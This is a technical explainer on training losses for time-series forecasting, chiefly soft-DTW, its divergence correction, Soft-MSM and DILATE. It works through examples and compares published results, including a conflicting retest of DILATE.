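| Soft-DTW, γ = 1 | 3.55 | 3.96 | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| Soft-DTW, γ = 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.38 |
| Soft-DTW, γ = 0.01 | 2.79 | 2.12 | 4.13 | 3.64 |
| Soft-DTW, γ = 0.001 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 3.99 | 3.29 |

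Each kind of loss did best on the measure it was designed for (pointwise error or DTW). With γ = 1, soft-DTW had almost no advantage over the pointwise loss even when forecasts were scored with DTW, and the clear gains came with γ at 0.01 and below. In plots, the networks trained with soft-DTW predicted abrupt changes more confidently. Cuturi and Blondel call these experiments preliminary. The results are given as ranks, which don't show how large the gains were, and since DTW tolerates delays, they also don't show whether the sharper changes came at the right time.

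### Strong smoothing flattens the forecast

An example with two time steps is enough to explain the poor result at γ = 1. Suppose the outcome and the forecast are both (0,1). Of the three alignment paths, the diagonal costs 0 and the other two cost 1 each, because they match a 0 with a 1. With γ = 1, soft-DTW is −log(1 + 2e⁻¹) ≈ −0.55, although the forecast is perfect.

The gradient is not zero either. The diagonal path has a probability of 0.58 and each detour 0.21. One detour matches the forecast's 0 with the outcome's 1, and the other matches the forecast's 1 with the outcome's 0, so the gradient is (−0.42, +0.42). Gradient descent therefore raises the first value and lowers the second until the forecast reaches (0.20, 0.80), where soft-DTW is −0.64.

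| γ | Soft-DTW of the perfect forecast | Forecast with the lowest soft-DTW | Share of the rise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.00001 | (0.00, 1.00) | 100% |
| 0.3 | −0.02 | (0.04, 0.96) | 92% |
| 1 | −0.55 | (0.20, 0.80) | 59% |
| 10 | −10.3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 51% |

Strong smoothing thus brings back the flattening that soft-DTW was meant to prevent. MSE flattens a forecast by averaging over possible futures, whereas strongly smoothed soft-DTW averages over neighbouring steps of a single outcome, so it flattens even an event whose timing is certain.

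Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, proved that with squared differences and any γ above 0, a forecast equal to the outcome never has the lowest soft-DTW. They also showed that soft-DTW keeps falling as γ grows and eventually becomes negative for any pair of series. It can be lower than the DTW cost by as much as γ times the logarithm of the number of paths, which is 10.8γ for eight steps and about 165γ for 96. A negative training loss therefore doesn't indicate a bug, and soft-DTW values for different γ are not comparable.

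### The soft-DTW divergence

Blondel and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the soft-DTW of each series with itself:

$$D_\gamma(\hat y,y)=\text{sdtw}_\gamma(\hat y,y)-\tfrac12\,\text{sdtw}_\gamma(\hat y,\hat y)-\tfrac12\,\text{sdtw}_\gamma(y,y).$$

This is called the soft-DTW divergence, and it is zero when the forecast equals the outcome. The middle term counteracts the flattening. A flatter forecast has more low-cost alignments with itself, so its soft-DTW cost against itself is more negative, and subtracting that cost raises the divergence. In the two-step example with γ = 1, the flattened forecast (0.20, 0.80) has a divergence of 0.08, so the perfect forecast now scores better.

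Blondel and colleagues proved that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two series are equal, for two ways of measuring the difference between values. These are the absolute difference, for series with one variable, and a slightly modified squared difference. For the ordinary squared difference, they proved only that the gradient is zero when the series are equal, and they conjecture from many numerical checks that the divergence is never negative. Holder and Bagnall treat that conjecture as established, although Blondel and colleagues did not prove it.

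Blondel and colleagues compared the losses on 84 UCR datasets, using a classifier that gives each series the label of its nearest neighbour. The divergence was better than soft-DTW, or within 1% of it, on 87% of the datasets, while soft-DTW was better than the divergence, or within 1% of it, on 53%. This is evidence about recognising similar series, and they did not test forecasting.

The correction adds computation because the forecast's term needs a second pass through a table of the same size. The outcome's term doesn't depend on the network, so training can leave it out of the gradient.

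### Choosing the smoothing strength

The effect of γ depends only on its size relative to the squared differences. Converting a load series from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies the squared differences by a million, so γ must also be a million times larger to have the same effect. Published values of γ are suitable only for series on a similar scale, usually series rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1.

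In the two-step example, a rise of height h keeps nearly its full size if γ is below a tenth of h² and loses about 40% when γ equals h². With γ = 0.1, a jump of 1 therefore keeps nearly its full size, while ripples of 0.3 shrink by roughly 40%. This can help when the ripples are noise, and Blondel and colleagues describe it as a denoising effect.

On the other hand, too small a γ brings back the problems of plain DTW. In the example with the unknown x, training can settle on either of two values a height h apart. If only two equally likely paths counted, these solutions would merge into one when γ exceeded h²/2. That much smoothing would keep only 73% of the rise in the two-step example, so no single γ gives both an easy search and a full-height forecast.

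Cuturi and Blondel ran into the same conflict when they used soft-DTW to average groups of ten series. They wanted the average with the lowest total DTW cost to the group, and they compared soft-DTW with DBA, an established method that repeatedly aligns the series and averages the matched values. When both methods started from the pointwise average, soft-DTW beat DBA on 4% of the datasets with γ = 1 and on 90% with γ = 0.001. But when soft-DTW averaged heartbeat recordings from a random start, γ = 0.01 produced a kink that none of the recordings had, while γ = 1 did not.

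One way around this conflict is to train the network on MSE first, so that its forecasts are already near a sensible solution when training switches to soft-DTW. A small γ is then less risky. Another is to start with a large γ and lower it during training. For standardised data, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are reasonable values to try. The comparison should use measures of timing and size on validation data, because soft-DTW values change with γ.

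### Memory and run time

Plain DTW needs to keep only one row of its table in memory at a time, but the backward pass of soft-DTW needs the whole table. Training also repeats the calculation for every series in a batch. Graphics processors (GPUs) can speed it up because the cells on the same anti-diagonal, a line running from bottom left to top right, don't depend on each other. For a horizon of k steps, the program goes through 2k − 1 anti-diagonals in order, filling all the cells in each at once.

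Shapira Weber and Freifeld (2026), in *SoftDTW-CUDA-Torch*, fixed three problems in an earlier, widely available GPU version for PyTorch. That version fell back to the CPU for series longer than 1,024 steps, used a lot of memory, and could produce invalid gradients when γ was below about 0.1, because the exponentials became too large for the number format. The new version prevents this overflow by doing the backward pass in logarithms. It also has a "fused" mode, which recomputes the squared differences as needed instead of storing them.

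The table gives their measurements for a batch of 32 pairs of series with 64 variables each, on an Nvidia GTX 1080, a consumer GPU from 2016.

| Steps | Earlier version | New version, standard mode | New version, fused mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 534 MB, 13 ms | 35 MB, 2.4 ms | 28 MB, 58 ms |
| 512 | 8,256 MB, 2,791 ms | 257 MB, 42 ms | 161 MB, 430 ms |
| 1,024 | out of memory | 946 MB, 189 ms | 562 MB, 2,877 ms |
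| 2,048 | out of memory | 3,672 MB, 1,069 ms | 2,134 MB, 13,319 ms |

Most forecasting horizons are shorter than 1,024 steps, so the standard mode is the better choice unless memory is very limited. The fused mode saves 20% to 42% of the memory in these tests but takes 10 to 24 times as long. In the standard mode, the time still grows faster than the horizon, while the time for MSE grows in proportion to it. The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists later variants of soft-DTW, including one whose computation grows linearly with the length of the series and one that limits the length of the path to prevent spurious matches.

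### Soft-MSM

Holder and Bagnall smoothed Move-Split-Merge (MSM), the edit distance that penalizes late events, instead of DTW. Smoothing the minimum does not make MSM differentiable everywhere, because the penalty for a split or merge also switches between a constant c and c plus an extra amount. Soft-MSM replaces this switch with a smooth transition and the absolute differences with squared ones, so it has a gradient everywhere.

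They repeated Cuturi and Blondel's averaging and clustering experiments on 112 UCR datasets. The table shows how often each smoothed method achieved a lower loss than the established averaging method for the same distance, such as DBA for DTW.

| γ | Averaging: Soft-MSM | Averaging: soft-DTW | Clustering: Soft-MSM | Clustering: soft-DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 48.6% | 87.2% | 10.6% |
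| 0.01 | 97.2% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 93.6% | 83.5% | 84.8% |

Soft-MSM worked well over a wider range of γ than soft-DTW, although γ = 1 smoothed both too much. It also clustered series more accurately, by over two percentage points on average. But it has the same bias as soft-DTW, in that the loss for two identical series is not zero. Holder and Bagnall give a corrected version but do not prove that it is never negative.

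They name forecasting as a possible use but did not test it. The explicit warping penalty would be an advantage there, because c controls how much delay is penalized. As in amerced DTW, however, the penalty applies only when the offset changes.

### Robot demonstrations at different speeds

Soft-DTW suits tasks in which small differences in timing don't matter. People who show a robot how to pick up a cup move at different speeds, and a robot that closes its gripper half a second later than the demonstrator still picks up the cup. A pointwise loss penalizes the delay anyway. In *SURE*, Zhang, Choo and colleagues (2026) addressed this for a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of robot movements. They added the soft-DTW divergence to the training loss and lowered γ from 0.1 to 0.005 or 0.001 during training. They also gave the network a new output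 layer that predicts a probability for each of many possible movements.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, SURE succeeded in 97.0% of attempts after 10,000 training steps. A baseline built on the same underlying model reached 87.1% after as many steps and 94.3% after 50,000. Much of the gain came from the new output layer. On one of the four groups of tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed the two changes separately:

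| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both changes | 99.0% |
| Without soft-DTW | 97.4% |
| Without the new output layer | 96.8% |
| Without either | 94.4% |

Soft-DTW therefore added 1.6 points on top of the new output layer and 2.4 points without it. These figures come from a single random seed. If each is based on 500 attempts, the usual number for this benchmark, 1.6 points is a difference of eight attempts, which could be chance. On real robots, SURE succeeded in 57.5% of attempts and the baseline in 41.7%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test soft-DTW separately there.

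Even here, their loss still constrains timing somewhat, because it includes the absolute error at each step and a penalty if the robot's final position in each short sequence is wrong.

### Why soft-DTW alone is not a forecasting loss

Soft-DTW largely ignores delays, which are often the most important errors in forecasting. It does increase slightly with a shift, because its value depends on the number of low-cost alignment paths as well as their costs, and a shift leaves fewer ways to match the quiet steps before and after an event. *Spatio-Temporal Alignments* (2019) shows that soft-DTW grows at least quadratically with the shift when γ is small, and *Averaging Spatio-temporal Signals using Optimal Transport and Soft Alignments* (2022) extends the analysis to larger γ.

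This effect is small in practice. When the outcome is (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0), a perfect forecast has 39 zero-cost paths, a forecast one step late has 25 and a forecast two steps late has 7. With γ = 0.1, their soft-DTW values are −0.37, −0.32 and −0.19, compared with 17.1 for the flat forecast. Being one step late adds only 0.04 to the loss, as much as predicting a peak of 3.8 instead of 4 at the right time. The divergence gives almost the same penalties, 0.04 for one step and 0.20 for two.

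Training can make little use of even this small difference. For the forecast that is one step late, the gradient is below 0.001 at every step, so training barely moves the peak. Gradient descent would have to lower the late peak while raising one at the right step, and the forecast halfway through that change has a DTW cost of 5. A larger γ would strengthen the penalty for delay, but it would also flatten the forecast. Because soft-DTW does so little to correct a delay, a network trained on it alone can settle on a delayed copy of the series, much like a persistence forecast.

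Forecasters therefore tend to combine soft-DTW with a loss that penalizes timing errors. Park and Bae (2026), in *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, forecast the wear of machine bearings and predict failure at the moment a health indicator crosses a threshold. They use soft-DTW to keep the forecast moving in the direction of wear, alongside one MSE for one-step forecasts and another for recursive ones. DILATE uses soft-DTW for the shape and adds a separate penalty for distortion in time.

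## DILATE: penalising wrong shape and wrong timing together

Le Guen and Thome took DILATE's penalty for delay from the warping path itself. The loss, whose name stands for "distortion loss including shape and time", adds a smoothed Temporal Distortion Index (TDI) to soft-DTW:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{shape}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{time}}.$$

The shape term is soft-DTW, and the weight α lies between 0 and 1. In Le Guen and Thome's tests, networks trained on DILATE matched the shape of the outcome better than networks trained on MSE, and its timing somewhat better, but their MSE was sometimes much higher. Another team later retested DILATE and found it worse than MSE on nearly every measure.

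An earlier paper, Rivest and Kohar's *A new timing error cost function for binary time series prediction* (2019), used dynamic time warping to build a differentiable penalty for timing errors, but it works only for binary series, in which each step is 1 if an event happens and 0 if not. It can't be used directly on wind power or river flow. A modeller could convert those series to binary with a threshold, but the binary values stay the same until a forecast crosses the threshold, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

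### From the warping path to a timing penalty

The ordinary TDI has the same problem. It measures how far the optimal warping path deviates from the diagonal. A small change in a forecast value usually leaves this path unchanged, so the TDI doesn't change and its gradient is zero. Where a different path becomes optimal, the TDI jumps.

Soft-DTW provides a smooth substitute for the path. Let $\Delta(i,j)=(y_i-\hat y_j)^2$ be the cost of matching outcome step i with forecast step j, and let $E(i,j)$ again be the probability that a randomly drawn path uses that match. Raising one matching cost by a small amount raises soft-DTW by that amount times the probability that a path uses the match. The table of probabilities is therefore the gradient of soft-DTW with respect to the matching costs:

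$$E(i,j)=\frac{\partial\,\text{soft-DTW}}{\partial \Delta(i,j)}.$$

The timing term multiplies each probability by a penalty for that match and adds up the results:

$$L_{\text{time}}=\sum_{i,j}E(i,j)\,\Omega(i,j),\qquad \Omega(i,j)=\frac{(i-j)^2}{k^2}.$$

DILATE's timing term is a weighted average of the TDI over all alignment paths. As the smoothing strength γ approaches 0, the term approaches the TDI of the optimal path, or the average TDI of the optimal paths if several tie.

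The table shows both terms for the outcome (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0), with γ = 0.01 and α = 0.5.

| Forecast | Shape term | Timing term | DILATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| One step late | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Two steps late | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| On time, half height | 4.46 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| Flat at 0 | 17.9 | 0.47 | 9.19 |
| Flat at 100 | 78,818 | 0.00 | 39,409 |

Unlike MSE, DILATE scores both late forecasts much better than the flat one, and unlike soft-DTW, it clearly separates a delay of one step from a delay of two. The timing term of the perfect forecast is slightly above zero because it averages over all the tied paths through the quiet steps.

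The table also shows that these settings penalise delays lightly. A one-step delay adds as much to the loss as predicting a peak of 3.7 instead of 4 at the right time. To make it add as much as predicting a peak of 3, a user would have to lower α to about 0.08.

The right α also depends on the units, because the shape term grows with the square of the series' values while the timing term has no units. If the same series is rescaled to a peak of 1, then with α at 0.5 a one-step delay is penalised about as much as forecasting the peak at 0.7. The right α depends on the horizon k too. A forecast that is one step late throughout has a timing term of about 1/k, so the penalty for the same delay is smaller on a longer horizon. A published value of α is therefore only a starting point for another dataset.

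### The gradient of the timing term

To train a network on the timing term, the program has to know how the path probabilities change when the forecast changes. These probabilities are already first derivatives of soft-DTW, so their changes are second derivatives. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if a path uses the match (i,j) and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the path's total penalty, the sum of Ω over its matches. Differentiating the average gives

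$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{time}}}{\partial \Delta(i,j)}=-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\text{Cov}(A_{ij},T),$$

where the covariance is taken over randomly drawn paths. If the paths through a match are more distorted than average, the covariance is positive, and gradient descent makes that match more expensive by moving the forecast value away from the outcome value. If they are less distorted than average, it makes the match cheaper.

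In the previous section's example, the outcome is (0,0,4,4) and the forecast is (0,x,4,4). Matching x with a 4 implies that the forecast rises one step early, so paths that do this are more distorted than paths that match x with a 0. When x is 2 and γ is 1, the gradient with respect to x is about +0.2 for the timing term and about +0.8 for soft-DTW. Both are positive, so gradient descent lowers x towards the correct value, 0.

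The gradient can also vanish when the forecast's timing is wrong. If a forecast copies the outcome exactly but one step late, every match on a low-cost path joins two equal values, so a small change in the forecast has no first-order effect on the cost of these matches. With γ = 0.01, the gradients of both terms are practically zero, although the loss is higher than for a perfect forecast. Real forecasts are never exact copies, but the example suggests that the timing term helps most while the network is still learning when an event occurs, and less once it predicts a sharp event at the wrong time.

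The table of second derivatives has $k^4$ entries, or about 85 million at a horizon of 96 steps. Training needs only the table's product with Ω, which a recursion published by Mensch and Blondel in 2018 computes in time proportional to $k^2$. Le Guen and Thome's implementation was 20 times as fast as PyTorch's automatic differentiation at a horizon of 20 steps and 35 times as fast at 100.

### Why the timing term means nothing alone

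The last row of the table shows an absurd forecast, 100 at every step, with a timing term of zero. Each extra match would add at least 9,216 to a path's total, so the diagonal, which has the fewest matches, has by far the lowest total. The timing term measures how distorted the paths with the lowest totals are, whether or not the values they match are similar.

A network trained on the timing term alone could therefore reduce its loss by moving its forecasts far from the outcome. When Le Guen and Thome varied α on one of their datasets, both the MSE and the shape error rose sharply as α approached 0. With α at 1, the forecasts had good shape but poor timing. The MSE was lowest between these extremes, and they considered 0.5 an acceptable compromise for that dataset.

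This limits how strongly a user can penalize delay by lowering α. It is safer to keep the shape term large enough to hold the forecast near the outcome, and to check the MSE and peak heights each time α goes down.

### Penalising late forecasts more than early ones

The penalty Ω doesn't have to be symmetric. With i for the outcome step and j for the forecast step, a forecast is late where j is greater than i. A reservoir operator who fears a late flood warning more than an early one could triple the penalty there:

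$$\Omega(i,j)=\frac{(i-j)^2}{k^2}\times\begin{cases}3 & \text{if } j>i\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the eight-step example, this raises the timing term from 0.13 to 0.37 for the forecast that is one step late, but only from 0.14 to 0.16 for the one that is one step early. The early forecast's term rises at all because some of the equally good paths through its quiet steps lie on the late side of the diagonal. Le Guen and Thome suggest such penalties but used the symmetric one in their experiments, so those experiments don't show how well an asymmetric penalty works in training.

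### The tangled variant

A simpler design puts the timing penalty into the search for the path. Each path's cost becomes a weighted sum of its mismatch and its distortion, and soft-DTW then runs as usual:

$$L^{t}=-\gamma\log\sum_{\text{paths}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,C+(1-\alpha)\,T}{\gamma}\right),$$

where C is the path's total matching cost. Le Guen and Thome call this the tangled version of DILATE. It is easier to program, since it only adds a fixed number to each cell of the cost table and needs no second derivatives.

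Some choices of Ω turn it into a smooth version of an older method. An infinite penalty outside a band gives the Sakoe-Chiba band. Le Guen and Thome call the version with a gradually growing penalty weighted DTW. Standard weighted DTW multiplies the matching cost by a weight, but this version adds the penalty to the matching cost, so it penalises a late copy of the right shape.

The drawback, as Le Guen's (2021) doctoral thesis explains, is that the path may no longer show the true alignment. Suppose the forecast is a copy of the three-step event from the example, one step late, with α at 0.5 and a small γ. For a peak of 4, the path follows the delay, because comparing the series step by step would add far more to the loss than the distortion does. For a peak below about 0.2, following the delay adds more distortion than it removes mismatch, so the path stays on the diagonal. The loss then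 compares the series step by step, and the small event receives the same double penalty as under MSE. DILATE avoids this by finding the alignment without regard to timing and penalising the distortion afterwards.

Le Guen and Thome compared the versions on artificial data, using a recurrent network. All the errors are averages over ten runs.

| Training loss | MSE (×100) | DTW | TDI | Hausdorff distance |
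|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILATE | 1.21 | 23.1 | 14.8 | 2.70 |
| Tangled, growing penalty | 1.36 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 2.85 |
| Tangled, band | 1.83 | 21.6 | 19.6 | 3.30 |

The tangled versions had lower DTW costs than DILATE. Le Guen and Thome describe the shape results as similar, but the DTW gap between DILATE and the version with the growing penalty is probably too large to be chance. DILATE had the lowest TDI, and the difference between those two on the Hausdorff distance was not statistically significant. Le Guen and Thome found similar results on their other two datasets. They also reported that the tangled version has smaller gradients when the delay is short.

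### How networks trained on DILATE performed

For their main test, Le Guen and Thome trained two small networks on three datasets with three losses (MSE, soft-DTW and DILATE). One network was fully connected, with a single layer of 128 neurons. The other was a recurrent network with 128 units that processes the past step by step and then produces the forecast. They ran each combination ten times.

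The synthetic dataset has 1,500 series of 40 steps, split equally between training, validation and testing. Each series has two peaks in its first 20 steps and a jump in level in its last 20. The height of the jump is the difference between the heights of the peaks, and its position depends on the distance between the peaks, plus a random shift of up to three steps. No network can predict the random shift, so even an ideal one would make some timing errors. ECG5000 contains heartbeat recordings, and the networks predicted 56 steps from the previous 84. Traffic contains hourly road occupancy in California, and the networks predicted the next day from the past week.

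Le Guen and Thome set γ to 0.01 throughout. They chose α on validation data so that training on DILATE would give a DTW error comparable to training on soft-DTW. This gave α = 0.5 for the synthetic and heartbeat data and α = 0.8 for Traffic. Each table cell lists the errors after training on MSE, soft-DTW and DILATE, in that order.

| Dataset and network | MSE (×100) | DTW | TDI |
|---|---|---|---|
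| Synthetic, fully connected | 1.65 / 4.82 / 1.67 | 38.6 / 27.3 / 32.1 | 15.3 / 26.9 / 13.8 |
| Synthetic, recurrent | 1.10 / 2.31 / 1.21 | 24.6 / 22.7 / 23.1 | 17.2 / 20.0 / 14.8 |
| ECG5000, fully connected | 31.5 / 70.9 / 37.2 | 19.5 / 18.4 / 17.7 | 7.58 / 38.9 / 7.21 |
| ECG5000, recurrent | 21.2 / 75.1 / 30.3 | 17.8 / 17.1 / 16.1 | 8.27 / 27.2 / 6.59 |
| Traffic, fully connected | 0.62 / 2.52 / 1.93 | 24.6 / 23.4 / 23.1 | 16.8 / 27.4 / 16.7 |
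| Traffic, recurrent | 0.89 / 2.22 / 1.00 | 24.6 / 22.6 / 23.0 | 15.4 / 22.3 / 14.4 |

Training on soft-DTW alone gave much worse timing in all six cases and at least doubled the MSE, while DILATE kept most of the gain in shape. The timing term therefore works as Le Guen and Thome intended.

The comparison with MSE training is more mixed. DILATE lowered the DTW cost by 6% to 17%, significantly in five of the six cases, and the TDI by 1% to 20%, significantly in three. But the MSE rose by 1% to 211%. Le Guen and Thome count the MSE as equivalent in three cases, but in the other three it was clearly worse. The largest increase was for the fully connected network on Traffic, where the MSE tripled from 0.62 to 1.93 while the DTW cost fell by 6% and the TDI stayed about the same.

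To check the results on measures other than DTW and TDI, Le Guen and Thome scored the recurrent networks with the Hausdorff distance and the ramp score. They aligned each forecast with the outcome before computing the ramp score, so that the score would not penalise a delay. DILATE's ramp scores were 14% better than those of MSE training on the synthetic data, 1% better on ECG5000 and 6% better on Traffic. The Hausdorff distance, which measures timing error, fell by less than a fifth of a step on each dataset, from 2.87 steps to 2.70 on the synthetic data, from 4.32 to 4.23 on ECG5000 and from 2.16 to 2.13 on Traffic.

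TDI improved more, but part of the gain may come from sharper forecasts, since matching a smooth forecast to a jagged outcome distorts the warping path. The thesis also reports Hausdorff distances for the fully connected networks. On ECG5000, DILATE had a worse distance than MSE training, at 4.7 steps against 4.1.

Le Guen and Thome compared their recurrent network, trained on DILATE, with TT-RNN, a more elaborate recurrent model trained on MSE. On Traffic, their network had a lower DTW cost (23.0 against 25.9) and a lower TDI (14.4 against 17.8), but a higher MSE. They took this as evidence that the loss lets simple networks outperform more complex ones. However, their network already had a DTW cost of 24.6 and a TDI of 15.4 when trained on MSE. About 70% of the advantage in timing and 45% of the advantage in shape therefore came from the network rather than the loss.

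### A changed baseline

The thesis repeats the main table, but the fully connected network trained with MSE now has a TDI of 24.8 on Traffic instead of 16.8. DILATE's TDI is still 16.7, so it now reduces timing error by a third, whereas the two were tied in 2019. The thesis doesn't explain the change, and its text still reports three significant improvements in TDI, although its table now shows four.

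The two versions also label the DTW and TDI figures with different scale factors, so ratios between losses on the same dataset are safer to use than the absolute values. It remains uncertain whether the Traffic network's timing improved when its MSE tripled.

### Larger networks and longer horizons

The journal follow-up, *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria*, tested DILATE on two stronger models, N-Beats and Informer. N-Beats is a deep stack of fully connected layers, and Informer is a transformer for long horizons. The paper also added two datasets. One records hourly electricity use and has a horizon of 24 steps. The other, ETTh1, records the temperature of an electricity transformer and has a horizon of 96 steps. Each table cell gives the errors after training on MSE and on DILATE.

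| Dataset and model | MSE | DTW | TDI | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, N-Beats | 13.6 / 13.3 | 24.9 / 23.4 | 13.8 / 14.4 | 2.8 / 2.7 |
| Synthetic, Informer | 10.4 / 11.8 | 20.1 / 18.5 | 13.1 / 11.6 | 2.5 / 2.4 |
| Electricity, N-Beats | 24.8 / 25.8 | 15.6 / 15.5 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 3.1 |
| Electricity, Informer | 38.1 / 37.8 | 18.9 / 18.5 | 6.5 / 5.7 | 2.1 / 1.9 |
| ETTh1, N-Beats | 32.5 / 26.0 | 3.9 / 2.9 | 21.6 / 11.4 | 5.7 / 6.4 |
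| ETTh1, Informer | 28.2 / 32.5 | 4.3 / 3.2 | 21.6 / 19.1 | 6.6 / 6.4 |

At the longest horizon, DILATE lowered the DTW cost by about a quarter for both models. The gains on hourly electricity use were small, and the DTW cost for N-Beats barely changed.

The results for N-Beats on ETTh1 are hard to interpret. DILATE halved one timing measure, the TDI, but slightly raised the other, the Hausdorff distance. It also gave a 20% lower MSE than training on MSE itself. A network that learned well from MSE should have the lowest MSE, so the baseline probably overfitted or stopped training at a poor solution, which may also explain some of DILATE's advantage on the other measures.

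This comparison omits Traffic, but a later table in the follow-up gives N-Beats results for it, alongside those of models that produce several forecasts at once. Training on DILATE raised the MSE of N-Beats on Traffic from 7.8 to 17.1, so the large increase on that dataset isn't specific to the small fully connected network. The follow-up reports that DILATE was equivalent to or better than MSE training in half the MSE comparisons, but that count excludes this result.

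In the follow-up, very small values of γ made training harder, with higher errors that varied more between runs, while large values blurred the path. Both studies therefore used 0.01. The follow-up also tested a version based on the soft-DTW divergence, which corrects soft-DTW's bias towards flattened forecasts. On the synthetic data, this version matched ordinary DILATE for the recurrent network and N-Beats and did worse for Informer. The lack of improvement is plausible because soft-DTW hardly flattens a forecast when γ is as small as 0.01.

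### A retest with the opposite result

*TILDE-Q* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced another loss and compared it with MSE and DILATE on the same three datasets, using the same kind of recurrent network. The table shows the errors after training on DILATE divided by those after training on MSE, so values below 1 favour DILATE.

| Dataset | Study | MSE | DTW | TDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Le Guen and Thome | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
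| Synthetic | Lee and colleagues | 1.21 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| ECG5000 | Le Guen and Thome | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ECG5000 | Lee and colleagues | 3.84 | 2.01 | 2.40 |
| Traffic | Le Guen and Thome | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Traffic | Lee and colleagues | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

In the retest, DILATE had worse timing than MSE training on all three datasets. Its only gains were in shape on the synthetic data, where its DTW distance was 3% lower and its longest common subsequence score was 9% higher. The longest common subsequence is less sensitive to noise than DTW. The largest disagreement is on ECG5000, where Lee and colleagues report an MSE of 0.827 for DILATE and 0.215 for MSE training.

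The two studies report nearly the same baseline. After training on MSE, Le Guen and Thome's recurrent network had an MSE of 0.212 on ECG5000 and 0.0110 on the synthetic data, where Lee and colleagues report 0.0107. The network and the data, including the scale of the series, must therefore have been very similar. The difference in their results comes from how the two teams trained on DILATE.

The DTW cost on ECG5000 also suggests that the retest's DILATE training went wrong, perhaps because of unsuitable settings or a poor local solution. With α at 0.5, half of DILATE is a smoothed DTW cost, yet the retest's network had twice the DTW cost of a network trained without that term. A loss that trades accuracy for shape should at least improve the shape. Soft-DTW alone did so for Le Guen and Thome on this dataset, where it gave an MSE of 0.751 but a slightly lower DTW cost than MSE training.

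The formula may also have differed. Lee and colleagues print the tangled formula under the name DILATE, but they say in their appendix that they used DILATE as its original paper described it. That paper presents the tangled formula only as a variant, so it is unclear which formula produced the numbers. Even if they used the tangled one, that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In Le Guen and Thome's own comparison, the tangled formula raised the MSE by 12% with a growing penalty and by 51% with a band, and it did not worsen the DTW cost.

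### Whether noise corrupts the path

Lee and colleagues blame noise for DILATE's result on ECG5000. They argue that because DTW matches values, noise and differences in scale can produce a false alignment, and the timing term then penalizes a delay that doesn't exist.

Keogh and Pazzani's test with an added bump showed that the mechanism is real, and smoothing offers little protection at the γ of 0.01 used in these experiments. At that value, differences of about 0.01 in path cost affect which paths count, and a mismatch of 0.1 between two values is enough to cause such a difference. The networks trained on MSE had a mean squared error of about 0.2 on ECG5000, so typical mismatches were above 0.4. The smoothed path must therefore have been close to the single lowest-cost path, with all its sensitivity to small errors.

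But noise cannot explain why the two studies disagree, because both used the same heartbeat recordings. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether DILATE got worse as noise increased. Noise in the path may be one reason DILATE raised the MSE on ECG5000 by 43% even in Le Guen and Thome's own test, but the retest does not show this.

Comparing a DILATE-trained network's DTW cost on validation data with that of the same network trained on MSE can reveal the failure seen in the retest. If the DILATE network's cost is higher, it has not learned the shape that the loss targets, and it is too early to change α to improve its timing. The scale of the series, the value of γ and the starting point of training are the things to check first.

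## Separating amplitude from phase in the frequency domain

DILATE measures timing error from a warping path, which small errors in height can distort. The Fourier transform separates timing from size without matching steps. It splits a series into sine waves, from a slow one that completes one cycle in the window to a fast one that changes direction at every step. Shifting the whole series changes the phases of these waves but not their amplitudes.

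In the eight-step example, the outcome (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0) and the forecast that is one step late have the same amplitudes. The delay shifts the phase of the eight-step wave by 45 degrees, the four-step wave by 90 degrees and the two-step wave by 180 degrees. The rule is exact here because only zeros enter and leave the window. In most real forecasts, a delay also moves part of an event across the edge of the window, which changes the amplitudes somewhat.

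Several training losses use this transform. One stops a network from lowering its error by underpredicting the size of an event it has mistimed, and others lower the MSE on standard benchmarks by a few percent. All of them still penalize a delay, although TILDE-Q was partly designed not to.

### Amplitude and coherence in the squared error

Let $a_f$ be the outcome's amplitude at frequency f and $\hat a_f$ the forecast's, scaled so that the squared amplitudes add up to the sum of the squared values. The sum of squared errors is then

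$$\sum_f\left[(\hat a_f-a_f)^2+2\,\hat a_f a_f\,(1-C_f)\right],$$

where $C_f$ is the coherence, the correlation between forecast and outcome at that frequency. In a single series, the coherence is the cosine of the phase error, so it is 1 for a wave that is on time and −1 for one that is half a cycle off. The term $(\hat a_f-a_f)^2$ is the amplitude part of the error, and the rest is the phase part.

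The forecast that is one step late has an amplitude part of 0 and a phase part of 20. The forecast that is on time but half as high has an amplitude part of 4.5 and a phase part of 0. The phase part also depends on the forecast's amplitude, so shrinking a late forecast lowers its error. At 4/9 of its height, the late forecast has an amplitude part of 5.6 and a phase part of 8.9, which lowers the total from 20 to 14.4.

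### A loss that does not reward shrinking

Subich and colleagues changed the phase part so that it depends on the larger of the two amplitudes:

$$\sum_f\left[(\hat a_f-a_f)^2+2\max(\hat a_f^2,\,a_f^2)\,(1-C_f)\right].$$

With this adjusted loss, shrinking the forecast no longer lowers the phase part. The loss is 20 for the late forecast at full height and 25.6 at 4/9 of that height, and it approaches 38 as the height approaches zero. It has no parameters to tune and is zero only when the forecast equals the outcome.

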